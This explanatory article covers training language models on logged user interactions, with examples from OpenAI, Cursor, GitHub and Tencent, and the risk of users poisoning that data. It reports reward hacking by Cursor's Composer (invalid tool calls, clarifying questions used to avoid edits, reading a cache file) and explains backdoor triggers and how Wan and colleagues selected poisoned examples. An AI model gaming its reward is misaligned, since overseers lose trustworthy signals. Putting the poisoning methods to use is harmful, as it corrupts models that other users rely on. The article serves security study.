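# Training language models on logged user interactions, and the risk of poisoned data from users

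## How logged interactions become training data

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Developers take much of their training text from the web and pay people to write and judge answers. Companies that offer language models also keep records of what users send, what the model answers and how users react, and some train later models on those records. The records are plentiful and close to what people actually want from a model, but anyone with access to the model can add to them, including people who want to make the next model wrong about something.

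Here, the provider is whoever records this traffic and may train on it: the model's developer, a company that builds a tool on top of the model, or a reseller. The account holder is the person or organisation that signed up for access. Other people's text may pass through the same account. For example, a shop with a chatbot on its website holds one account, and every customer who types into the chatbot is an end user.

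### What a log record holds

A log record stores one interaction's input, the model's response, any rating or follow-up, and the account it came from. Researchers usually keep only three parts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) write a record as $(x, y^{\log}, u)$ in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, where $x$ is the user's task and any preceding context, $y^{\log}$ is the logged response and $u$ is the user's next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the same triple in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* and point out that one conversation gives several overlapping records, because each later input contains all the earlier turns. They obtained about 50,000 records from 14,000 conversations.

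The input can include much more than what the user typed into a chat box. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it would train on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. GitHub may collect prompts and chat messages, the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names, the structure of the repository, the user's navigation through it, the suggestions the user accepted or modified, and thumbs up or down ratings. A comment in a source file can therefore end up in a record even if nobody addressed it to the model.

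The rest of this section uses one invented record as an example. A programming library has a function `copy_table(source, target)`. A user mistakenly writes that `copy_table` takes the target first, and asks for the line that copies the table `orders` into the table `backup`. The model correctly answers `copy_table(orders, backup)` and notes that the source comes first. The reversed call would overwrite the live orders with an old backup. The user votes the answer down and replies, "Wrong, the target comes first."

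A provider can train on this record in four ways. It can keep only the prompt and have someone else supply the answer, treat the exchange as text to imitate, use the vote, or turn the user's behaviour into a score. The user's influence over the later model varies greatly among these methods.

### The prompt alone, with an answer from someone else

The most cautious practice is to keep only the user's question and discard everything after it. The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how customers' prompts were handled. That account is now out of date, because OpenAI's current terms, set out in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, exclude traffic from its API (the interface through which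 other software calls the model) from training by default and include personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out.

In 2022 the prompts came from API customers using the Playground, a web page for trying models by hand. Ouyang and colleagues left out traffic from customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground, where a pop-up message warned users each time they switched to an InstructGPT model that their prompts might train later models. The team then removed near-duplicates, which it identified by their long shared openings, and limited each customer to about 200 prompts. The main text gives this limit per user ID, but the appendix gives it per organisation, which may have many users. The team split the training, validation and test data by user ID, so that no customer whose prompts trained the model also supplied prompts for testing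 it. Finally, it filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts.

About 40 contractors, whom the team had screened and instructed, supplied the human judgement. Their work went into three datasets:

- For supervised fine-tuning, labellers wrote the answer they wanted the model to give. Of the 12,725 training prompts, only 1,430 came from customers; labellers had written the others themselves.
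- For the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Here 26,584 of 33,207 training prompts came from customers.
- For reinforcement learning, the 31,144 training prompts all came from customers and had no human labels. The model answered, and the reward model scored the answer.

A reward signal is the number that tells training how good a response was. In InstructGPT the reward model produced that number, after learning it from the rankings. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, and for a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ the training loss is

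$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $r_\theta$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two scores stands for the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of 2 means that the model expects the labeller to choose the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the version that had learned from written answers.

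Under this procedure the user controls only the prompt, but prompts determine which subjects the model practises, and they can contain false premises. Our user's downvote and angry reply drop out, but the claim that the target comes first stays in the prompt. A labeller who looks up the library will write the correct call, but one who doesn't may well take the user's word, particularly since Ouyang and colleagues had labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness when producing training data (they reversed the order for the final evaluations). The protection therefore depends on the labeller's knowledge of the subject, which may be poor for an obscure library.

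### The exchange as text to imitate

Paying people to answer thousands of prompts is slow. The log already contains an answer to each of them, and a provider can simply train on it. Given the input $x$, supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token of the logged response $y$ by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to a token after the input and the tokens before it. The formula has no term for whether the response was right.

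As a check on their own method, Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the logged responses in a public collection of conversations. They report that its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The model got worse because some of the responses came from older and weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had voiced some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A provider that trains on its own recent traffic would avoid responses from older models, but its data would still include conversations in which users were dissatisfied.

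Logged interactions therefore need a filter, and the easiest one to obtain is the user's reaction. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a system that retrained a small model each night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. In one version, the judge saw only the request and the user's reaction, not the result. On a customer-service benchmark where the simulated customer could read the conversation but not the database, 80% of the accepted examples were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and the users were simulated, so the percentage may not hold for larger models or real users. But whenever user reactions are the filter, the people who supply them decide which exchanges the model learns to imitate.

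A user can therefore influence imitation in three ways. The user writes the input, steers the response (by asking the model to repeat a sentence, say, or to reason from a given premise), and, where reactions act as the filter, determines whether the record is included. Our record does little harm under imitation, because its response is correct and the downvote would only keep it out. But suppose the user repeats the claim, the model responds with `copy_table(backup, orders)`, and the user thanks it warmly. That exchange becomes a separate record that passes the filter, and training on it teaches the model the reversed call word for word.

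### The rating in preference tuning

Preference tuning makes responses that people rated well more likely and those they rated badly less likely, whereas imitation can only make a response more likely. A provider can tune on preferences through a reward model, as with InstructGPT, using users' votes in place of the labellers' rankings. Two other methods work without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, while Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't require pairs. As Kongsilp notes in a review of these methods, KTO needs only a yes or no on each response, which is what a thumbs button provides.

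When users rate responses, the model still generates the text, but the user chooses the prompt, which responses to rate, and whether training should encourage or discourage each one. The provider may train on a rated response without anyone there having reviewed it. A rating can also give the provider more data to train on. For example, OpenAI may use the entire conversation around a rating, even when the user has otherwise opted out.

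A yes-or-no method would use the downvote in our record to make `copy_table(orders, backup)` less likely after similar prompts. The vote does not contain the false claim or specify what should replace the rejected call. But two arguments can go in only two orders, so some of the probability taken from the correct order will probably shift to the wrong one. A method that needs pairs could not use the downvote alone. The user would have to regenerate the answer until the reversed call appeared and then upvote it, which would give the provider a complete pair with the wrong call labeled as the better one.

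### Behaviour as a reward signal

Most users never press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but a provider can also compute a reward signal from whether they keep or delete generated code, ask again, rephrase, complain or leave. The company behind the coding tool Cursor does this on a large scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) mentions tracking whether an edit survives in the user's code. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an integration in which one component receives requests, responses and the user's acceptance or rejection, a second computes a reward from them, and a third updates the model's weights.

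Reactions are sparse, and the provider may want scores for responses that no user saw. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chat model in production, describes training a small classifier for each kind of signal, such as an emoji reaction or a request to regenerate. The classifier predicts from the context and the response whether the signal will occur. The developers experiment with these predictions while optimising the chat model, and they call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. The classifier matters for security because it generalises, so one user's reaction, once it has shifted the classifier, affects the scores of responses to other people.

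The follow-up message is the richest signal of all. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn it into a separate score for every token. They show the model the user's next message $o$ alongside the original input, and compute how much this changes the probability of each token that the model had written. If the $i$-th token had probability $p_i$ without $o$ and has probability $q_i$ with it, the token's score is

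$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i.$$

Tokens that become less likely given the user's next message get a negative score, and training lowers their probability. If a user asks for a yes or no and then complains about getting a full sentence, the extra words get the negative scores. When the next message has nothing to do with the response, the scores stay close to zero.

If $o$ is instead "Wrong, the target comes first" and the model tends to defer to corrections, `orders` becomes an unlikely first argument, and the update carries that deference into later conversations where nobody has made the claim. If the model relies on what it learned about the library elsewhere, the update changes little. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not by itself separate benign signals from adversarial ones.

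Li and colleagues try to be more selective about what the model learns from each message. Their system splits each follow-up into parts and has the model itself sort them. A part that any valid answer must satisfy, such as a factual correction, changes the model's default behaviour. An optional refinement applies only where it fits, and the model learns nothing from ambiguous, conflicting or unrelated content. This makes sense for honest users, who often mix a correction with a new request. But our user's reply looks like a factual correction, so if the model cannot tell that it is false, it will sort the reply into the category with the widest effect.

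The provider chooses the formula for calculating the reward, but a user who supplies the reaction controls its inputs. Deleting a suggestion conveys little more than a downvote does. A written complaint can say what the model should have written instead, so a user can put a specific falsehood in it. It is less certain whether this extra content helps when users are honest. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the content of users' complaints as well as the fact that they complained, and saw improvement on short questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones.

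### Poisoning and its aims

Data poisoning is an attack on a model through its training data. A poisoned example is one that someone supplied on purpose to make the model trained on it behave wrongly, and the poisoning share is the percentage of training examples that are poisoned. If one organisation had used its full quota of 200 prompts to poison InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning data, the poisoning share of that data would have been about 0.6%. Whether an example is poisoned depends on intent, which logs don't record. Someone who misremembers the order of two arguments leaves the same record as someone who swaps them on purpose, and training on either record has the same effect on the model.

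*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning makes the model worse in general. A group of users who voted down correct answers on every subject would be attempting this. The provider would probably notice, because ordinary performance measures would fall. Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on only a few chosen inputs. The reversed `copy_table` call is an example, and testing would reveal it only if someone happened to test that function.

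A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. In our example, the model would give the correct call unless the prompt mentioned, say, a certain company's project name. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the attacker needs the behaviour to appear reliably with the trigger and the model to perform as before without it. Standard evaluations are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they can miss the backdoor.

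The taxonomy also classifies attacks by how much control the attacker has, and these categories fit the uses of a log record fairly well. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies examples but cannot choose their labels, as when people submit files to a malware database and antivirus software classifies them. A user whose prompts go to paid labellers is in much the same position. In label flipping, the attacker attaches wrong labels, as a user does by casting a false vote. Vassilev and colleagues observe that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, though the work they summarise dealt largely with image classifiers.

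Three related problems differ from poisoning through logged interactions. Prompt injection occurs when prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, according to the short definition that accompanies OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. It works while the model is running and changes no weights, so its direct effect ends when the text leaves the model's context, though the log of the attack can still become training data later. Poisoning scraped web pages does change weights, but the attacker needs no account with the provider. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of buying lapsed domains that a public dataset still lists and putting new content on them. A customer who fine-tunes a private copy of a model also changes its weights, and may remove its safety training in the process. But that copy belongs to the customer, whereas a model trained on logs goes out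 to everyone who uses the service.

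## The case for training on user interactions

When a provider trains on its logs, one user's correction can fix a mistake for everyone else. The companies that argue for this most openly make coding tools, where it is fairly easy to see whether users kept what the model wrote. They claim that models learn things from real traffic that they would not learn elsewhere. Another argument is that an individual user can do little harm through the logs, so the risk is low.

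### What simulated users leave out

A developer can train a coding model without any users by giving it an isolated copy of a codebase, setting a task and scoring the result, for instance by running tests. Much of the training of Composer works this way. Composer is the model used in Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's behalf. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training sessions that offer the same tools as the product and run against a duplicate of Cursor's servers.

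In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues agreed that this approach has worked very well, but pointed out that it reproduces users badly, because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. A second language model can play the user, but then the coding model is trained on every difference between the simulated user and a real programmer. If the simulated user always explains each request fully, for example, the coding model gets no practice with people who don't. Training on real sessions avoids this error because the data comes from the customers the model will serve.

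The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares public coding benchmarks with one that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. The median request in Cursor's benchmark is 390 characters long, while the typical task description in public benchmarks runs from 1,185 to 3,055 characters. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two widely used public sets. Developers could write shorter and harder practice tasks, so these figures don't prove that simulation must fail, but they show that a respected set of tasks can differ greatly from what programmers type into an assistant.

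A model can also sometimes tell training from production and behave differently in each, according to Federico Cassano, who worked on Composer, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A good score in a simulation would then be less informative.

GitHub needed a model for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature that proposes the programmer's next change. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* reports that the company first trained on internal pull requests, which are finished sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse than an ordinary language model without the extra training. Pull requests show the final changes but omit the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts and the many moments when the right suggestion was no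 suggestion.

GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, and a model trained on those recordings was the first to beat the untuned models. Because GitHub tried both kinds of data for the same purpose, this is better evidence than the general argument that realistic data helps. But the recordings came from a planned collection among staff, and GitHub also found that a smaller, high-quality set of edits produced better models than a larger, less curated one. The results therefore support training on real behaviour more clearly than they support training on unfiltered logs.

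### A new version every five hours

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, a model that predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Pressing the Tab key accepts it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, puts the traffic at over 400 million requests a day and explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

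$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

A model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion when $p$ is at least 25% and show nothing otherwise. Cursor's actual formula also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

To move the weights towards higher rewards, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. It pushes the log probability of each suggestion up or down in proportion to the reward that the suggestion earned:

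$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,R(s,a)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the suggestion, $R$ is its reward and $J$ is the average reward. The equation holds only when the suggestions come from the version of the model about to be updated. After each update, Cursor therefore has to deploy the new version and collect users' reactions to it, which took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

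The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both percentages are relative and programmers had the same number of opportunities with each model, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer unwanted ones to ignore, which makes it easier to concentrate. It would be hard to train a model to do this using only finished code, because finished code doesn't show the suggestions that annoyed people.

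An agent's work is harder to score than a short suggestion, because one request may lead to many edits and commands. The cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe for Composer is nevertheless similar:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, and software on users' machines records how they respond.
2. The company gathers billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into reward signals.
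3. The training system calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the weights, and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluations, including the benchmark built from its engineers' sessions, and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the next cycle begins.

The whole process takes about five hours. Users usually react to an edit within an hour, so their reactions arrive in time to be used. Jackson and colleagues want the data to come from the current checkpoint, or nearly so, because training on older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also need large batches because the signal is noisy even with fresh data. One person deletes an edit because it was wrong and another because the plan changed, so only averaging over many people can identify bad edits.

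Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare results between users given different versions of a product. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. These changes are modest, but they were measured on users' own work rather than on prepared tasks. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. They also don't compare the method with an equal amount of extra training in simulation, so the figures show that live training helped, but not that it helped more than extra simulated training would have.

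Cursor also still trains on simulated tasks. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, that model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the earlier Composer 2. Training on user interactions seems to supplement simulation, at least for the larger jumps in ability.

### When the model games the reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a model's reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues consider it a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, because the model could exploit every part of the product that collects or interprets a user's reaction. They describe two cases.

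The first involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so invalid calls received no penalty, while valid attempts that failed received a negative reward and became less likely. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

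The second case was harder to spot because the behaviour often looks sensible. Part of the reward was based on Composer's edits, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward countered the shift away from editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

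GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an early version of its reinforcement learning favoured longer completions, and the model padded its code with comments until the developers added a penalty for unnecessary ones. Models can also exploit flaws in simulated tasks. Cursor found Composer 2.5 recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working out the solution.

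Jackson and colleagues use this to argue for live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark may expose the cheating. Real users have work to finish, and they complain or leave when the model wastes their time. An attempted hack can therefore show the company a flaw in the reward that it can fix.

This is persuasive as long as the people giving the reactions want working code. In both of Cursor's cases, the model exploited the reward while users behaved normally, and their behaviour helped expose the problem. A user who wants the model to get something wrong can send a false bug report, and nothing in the cycle marks it as false. Jackson and colleagues mention no test with hostile users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists additional evaluations of ambiguous requests, instruction following, unwanted editing, code quality and interruptions,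 but these all concern how well the model serves a cooperative user.

On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one reader of the post asked whether a small share of users could keep choosing a malicious Python package for some niche task until Composer recommended it to others. Evaluations before deployment could miss this, as they could other targeted poisoning.

### Learning from what programmers keep

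In the year before it announced its new training policy for Copilot, GitHub began including interaction data from Microsoft employees in its training. It reports "meaningful improvements" in the announcement, including higher acceptance rates in multiple programming languages, but gives no figures and doesn't say what else changed in the models at the same time. The company's experience with next edit suggestions makes the claim credible, but an outsider cannot tell how large the benefit was.

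GitHub found that optimising Copilot heavily for acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little effort. It now also counts the characters that users accept and then keep in their code. This is closer to what programmers care about and is similar to Cursor's measure of whether an edit persists.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Tencent that goes further and trains on the retained code itself. The researchers applied it to CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. CodeBuddy fills in code at the cursor. Each request contains the text before and after the cursor, and the editor keeps sending new requests as the programmer works, so later requests show what ended up in the gap, whether the programmer accepted the suggestion, changed it or typed something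 else.

Echo follows each gap until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, and then extracts the code in the gap. A second language model trims this code to what a single suggestion should have contained. A verifier removes samples with invalid syntax, inconsistent variables, hard-coded credentials, malicious patterns or personal information. The team also kept fewer of the samples to which a language model assigned very low probability, since these often came from people pasting in large blocks of code. The remaining code is the target for supervised fine-tuning, and the text on either side of the gap is the input.

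Dong and colleagues trust this data because the users are responsible for the outcome. Pressing a thumbs-up button has no consequences for the user, whereas a programmer who reverses the arguments of `copy_table` in working code will damage their own data, and so has a strong reason to find and correct the error. If users are honest, the final version should therefore be more reliable than a vote or a first reaction. This reasoning doesn't apply to a user who types the reversed call into a file that nobody will ever run, because the error won't damage their data.

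The main training set had 50,000 samples, and the model was a 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder. The baseline was a model trained only on conventional data. Over five months inside Tencent Cloud, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of code that came from the model rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. During those months the team kept improving how it extracted, rewrote, filtered and mixed the data, so the gain came from the whole pipeline, not just from adding user edits.

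The model might have learned only the habits of Tencent's own programmers, so the team also deployed it to external users. Their acceptance rate was 37.55%, against 25.01% for the conventionally trained model, and it was higher in every programming language the team reports separately. Dong and colleagues don't explain how they assigned external users to the two models, so the exact difference is somewhat uncertain. But a gap of 12 percentage points is much larger than any in Cursor's tests, and it suggests that corrections from one group of programmers can help another. In a separate offline test on Python, results generally improved as the training set grew to 200,000 samples, with some outliers.

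The Echo paper acknowledges one weakness involving honest users. The code a programmer leaves behind may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack to meet a deadline, and Echo would still treat it as the right answer. The paper predicts that this problem will grow as the model improves, and proposes a more thorough automatic assessment of quality.

### Why one user might not matter

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists and disputes three reasons why people have regarded training on user feedback as low-risk. It reports experiments in which a user, using only prompts and votes, planted false facts in a model of about 7 billion parameters. Each of the three reasons still describes a real obstacle for an attacker.

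The first is that many users average out one. Someone who sends Tab a thousand requests in a day supplies 0.00025% of its traffic. Jain's simplified reward gives a rough idea of what it would take to override everybody else. Suppose that honest users accept a particular bad suggestion 10% of the time, while malicious users always accept it. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the reactions is malicious, the overall acceptance rate is

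$$0.1(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon = 0.1 + 0.9\varepsilon,$$

and it passes the 25% threshold only when $\varepsilon$ is greater than one sixth. Against 10,000 honest reactions, the attackers would need more than 2,000 of their own.

Averaging gives less protection when few users see a suggestion. By the same calculation, if only ten honest users ever see it, three malicious acceptances are enough. Most of the 400 million daily requests have nothing to do with `copy_table`, so honest reactions to them offer no evidence about the order of its arguments. The calculation is crude because a real model doesn't learn about each suggestion separately, and honest reactions to similar functions may help. Still, the protection comes mainly from users who ask about the same thing, and for an obscure library that group can be very small.

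The second reason is that preference tuning was thought to change a model's style and not its knowledge. Hillel and colleagues cite earlier research that describes its effects as shallow, altering tone, helpfulness or the tendency to refuse but not the facts the model has learned. This is plausible because a model learns its facts from an enormous amount of text in its initial training, whereas preference tuning uses far less data and typically penalizes drifting from the earlier version. On this view, a campaign of downvotes against `copy_table(orders, backup)` might make the model more apologetic about its answer without changing which table it puts first.

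This argument is most convincing for facts the model learned firmly in its initial training, such as the capital of France, which appears in thousands of documents. It is less convincing for a new library that the initial training data barely covered. It also applies only to preference tuning. Echo uses supervised fine-tuning on the text that users left in their files, and its developers want this training to add knowledge the model lacked.

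The third reason is that users can only rate the model's responses, not write them, so an upvote can only reinforce something the model produced. If the model never reverses the arguments of `copy_table`, an attacker has no reversed call to upvote and can't upload one to the training set.

This limits a user who asks ordinary questions and votes on the answers, but a user can also steer the response through the prompt. The limit disappears when a provider also trains on users' words. In Echo, the final text may be entirely the user's, and a follow-up message can contain the user's own correction.

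### Whether an attacker can reach the data

A broader objection is that most published poisoning attacks on language models assume the adversary can insert poisoned examples into the training data or modify some of the existing ones. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews these attacks and finds that papers often don't justify this assumption. An experiment that begins with poison already in the dataset can show what the poison does, but not how likely anyone is to get it there.

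This is a serious gap for many datasets. He and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, whose developers filtered web pages for safety and quality before using them in initial training, and supervised the generation and annotation of later training data. Large developers also keep most of their datasets private, so an outsider may not know what to attack, let alone be able to alter it.

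The second part of the critique is that researchers usually test the model right after the stage they have poisoned, while real development continues. A model typically goes through initial training on raw text, then instruction tuning on example answers, then preference tuning. An attacker who corrupts the instruction data does not control the later preference data, and He and colleagues cite evidence that preference tuning can dilute or neutralise the poison. The way people use the trained model can also weaken the effect; for instance, putting a few correct examples in the prompt has counteracted poison from instruction tuning.

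He and colleagues want researchers to demonstrate a realistic route into the data and to check whether the effect of poisoning survives later stages. They don't conclude that poisoning is harmless, and they suggest some routes themselves, such as posing as a paid annotator or using ordinary queries to plant malicious records in an agent's memory.

Their first objection is much weaker when a provider trains on its logs. It rests on the premise that developers control data collection and that regular users cannot reach it. Once a company announces that it trains on interactions, anyone whose account falls under the policy can submit material by using the product, though they can't be sure it will be selected. CodeBuddy handles roughly 2.7 million requests a day, according to Dong and colleagues, and its main training set held 50,000 samples, so a user could have little confidence that any particular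 edit would reach the model.

Feedback from users often enters near the end of training, in preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so fewer later stages remain to undo the effects of poisoned feedback. But a provider that retrains every few hours adds a new stage each time. If Composer started to reverse the arguments of a popular function, programmers would delete the broken code, and the next cycle would push the model back towards the correct order. This self-correction is an advantage over a model that stays fixed for months, but it depends on honest users encountering the error. They would rarely do so with an obscure function, and almost never with a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.

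Supporters can also point to existing products. Jackson and colleagues, GitHub, and Dong and colleagues all describe models that learned from people at work, and none of them reports that users poisoned one. Hillel and colleagues base their warning on simulated logs, not on an incident at a provider. This is some evidence for the supporters' case, but it would be stronger if the companies had described looking for such attacks. The figures they publish (acceptance rates, edits that persist, and dissatisfied replies) are averages over all users, so they would hardly change if poisoning reversed a call in one little-used library.

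## The case that text written by users can corrupt a model

The best-known story of users corrupting a deployed chatbot is about Tay, which Microsoft released on 23 March 2016. People could chat with it on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe, and it answered in the style of a young American woman. Microsoft said on the bot's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours of the launch, Tay had praised Hitler and wished death on feminists, and Microsoft had withdrawn it.

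Three experiments from 2023 and 2024 give better evidence that users can poison a model than Tay, which people often cite as proof. In these experiments, researchers trained models on text that an attacker might have submitted and measured what changed. The public record doesn't show whether users poisoned Tay, and much of what it posted can be explained without any training on their messages.

### What is known about Tay

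Tay had a function for repeating text, and CNN (2016) reported that anyone who told it to "repeat after me" could make it post whatever they typed. Other users found ways to make it agree with hateful statements. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a game in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, and users gave it a picture of Hitler. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and more people joined in.

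In a statement to eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*), a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee, the company's head of research, published an apology two days after the launch, and Vanian (2016) reported it the same day in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this one. He didn't explain the oversight or say whether users' messages had changed the model's weights.

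A program can repeat a sentence without learning anything from it. *Repeat After Me*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, argues that this explains the incident. It quotes a review by The Verge of more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets, which found that many of the worst were copies of what users had typed. The Guardian reported an exception: when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". This reply doesn't look like a copy of what the user typed, but it could have come from the text that Microsoft trained Tay on before the launch, or from stored conversations that the bot searched for replies. In either case, Tay's weights would not have changed.

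On the day of the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. This is only weak evidence that Tay was further trained on those conversations, since a company can also tailor replies by keeping notes on each user.

Later accounts are more definite that Tay was trained on users' messages. Microsoft and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, released a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that lists Tay as a case of poisoned training data. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a later version of the entry, adds that the repeat function skewed Tay's dataset towards racist language. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) also describes Tay as a bot that trained on its conversations, but it cites Lee's apology, which contains no such description. Microsoft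 may well have known more when it helped to write the catalogue, but it has not shown which messages, if any, entered a training run.

Tay is still useful evidence about motive, because large numbers of people tried to make it offensive for fun and organised themselves within hours. Its repeat function also shows how a user's words can be logged as the bot's own. Once Tay had repeated a slur, the log would have recorded it as Tay's response, and a provider that trained the next model to imitate the exchange would have taught it to produce the slur.

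### Planting a wrong association

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a small number of submitted examples could change a model's response to a chosen phrase. They assumed that the attacker could place roughly 50 to 500 examples in a much larger training set but could not see the model's weights. They attacked Tk-Instruct, a research model made by fine-tuning Google's T5 on a public collection of tasks to which anyone could contribute. They tested versions with 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

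The paper illustrates the danger with Joe Biden's name, but most of its tests used "James Bond" as the trigger. Its introduction mentions 100 poisoned examples and 36 poisoned tasks together, though they come from two separate experiments. The 100 examples were used in an experiment on classification, and the 36 tasks in one on making the model fail at any task.

In the classification experiment, the attacker wanted the model to classify any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. The training data came from ten datasets with about 500 examples each, half of them about sentiment and half about toxic comments. The attacker spread poisoned examples over five of these datasets, and 100 such examples made up roughly 2% of the training data. Wan and colleagues then took negative texts from 13 other datasets, added a mention of James Bond to each, and counted how often the model classified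 them as positive.

They chose the poisoned examples by asking which texts would move the model most. Consider a very simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, multiplies each count $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, and converts the total into a probability $p$ that the text is positive. If the training label is "positive", the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight $w_T$ is

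$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -x_T(1-p),$$

where $x_T$ is the number of times the trigger appears. Training moves the weight in the opposite direction, so $w_T$ rises in proportion to $x_T(1-p)$. A text that mentions the trigger once and that the classifier already considers 90% likely to be positive contributes 0.1. A text that mentions it three times and that the classifier considers only 20% likely to be positive contributes 2.4, which is 24 times as much.

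A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, but Wan and colleagues found that the same reasoning worked well enough. They took a large set of texts, replaced people's names with the trigger, and gave each text the score

$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{count}(x)) - \mathrm{Norm}(p(\mathrm{POS} \mid x)),$$

where Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 over the whole set. The attacker obtains $p$ from a similar model of their own, so they don't need access to the victim. The highest scores go to texts that repeat the trigger and that the model expects to be negative.

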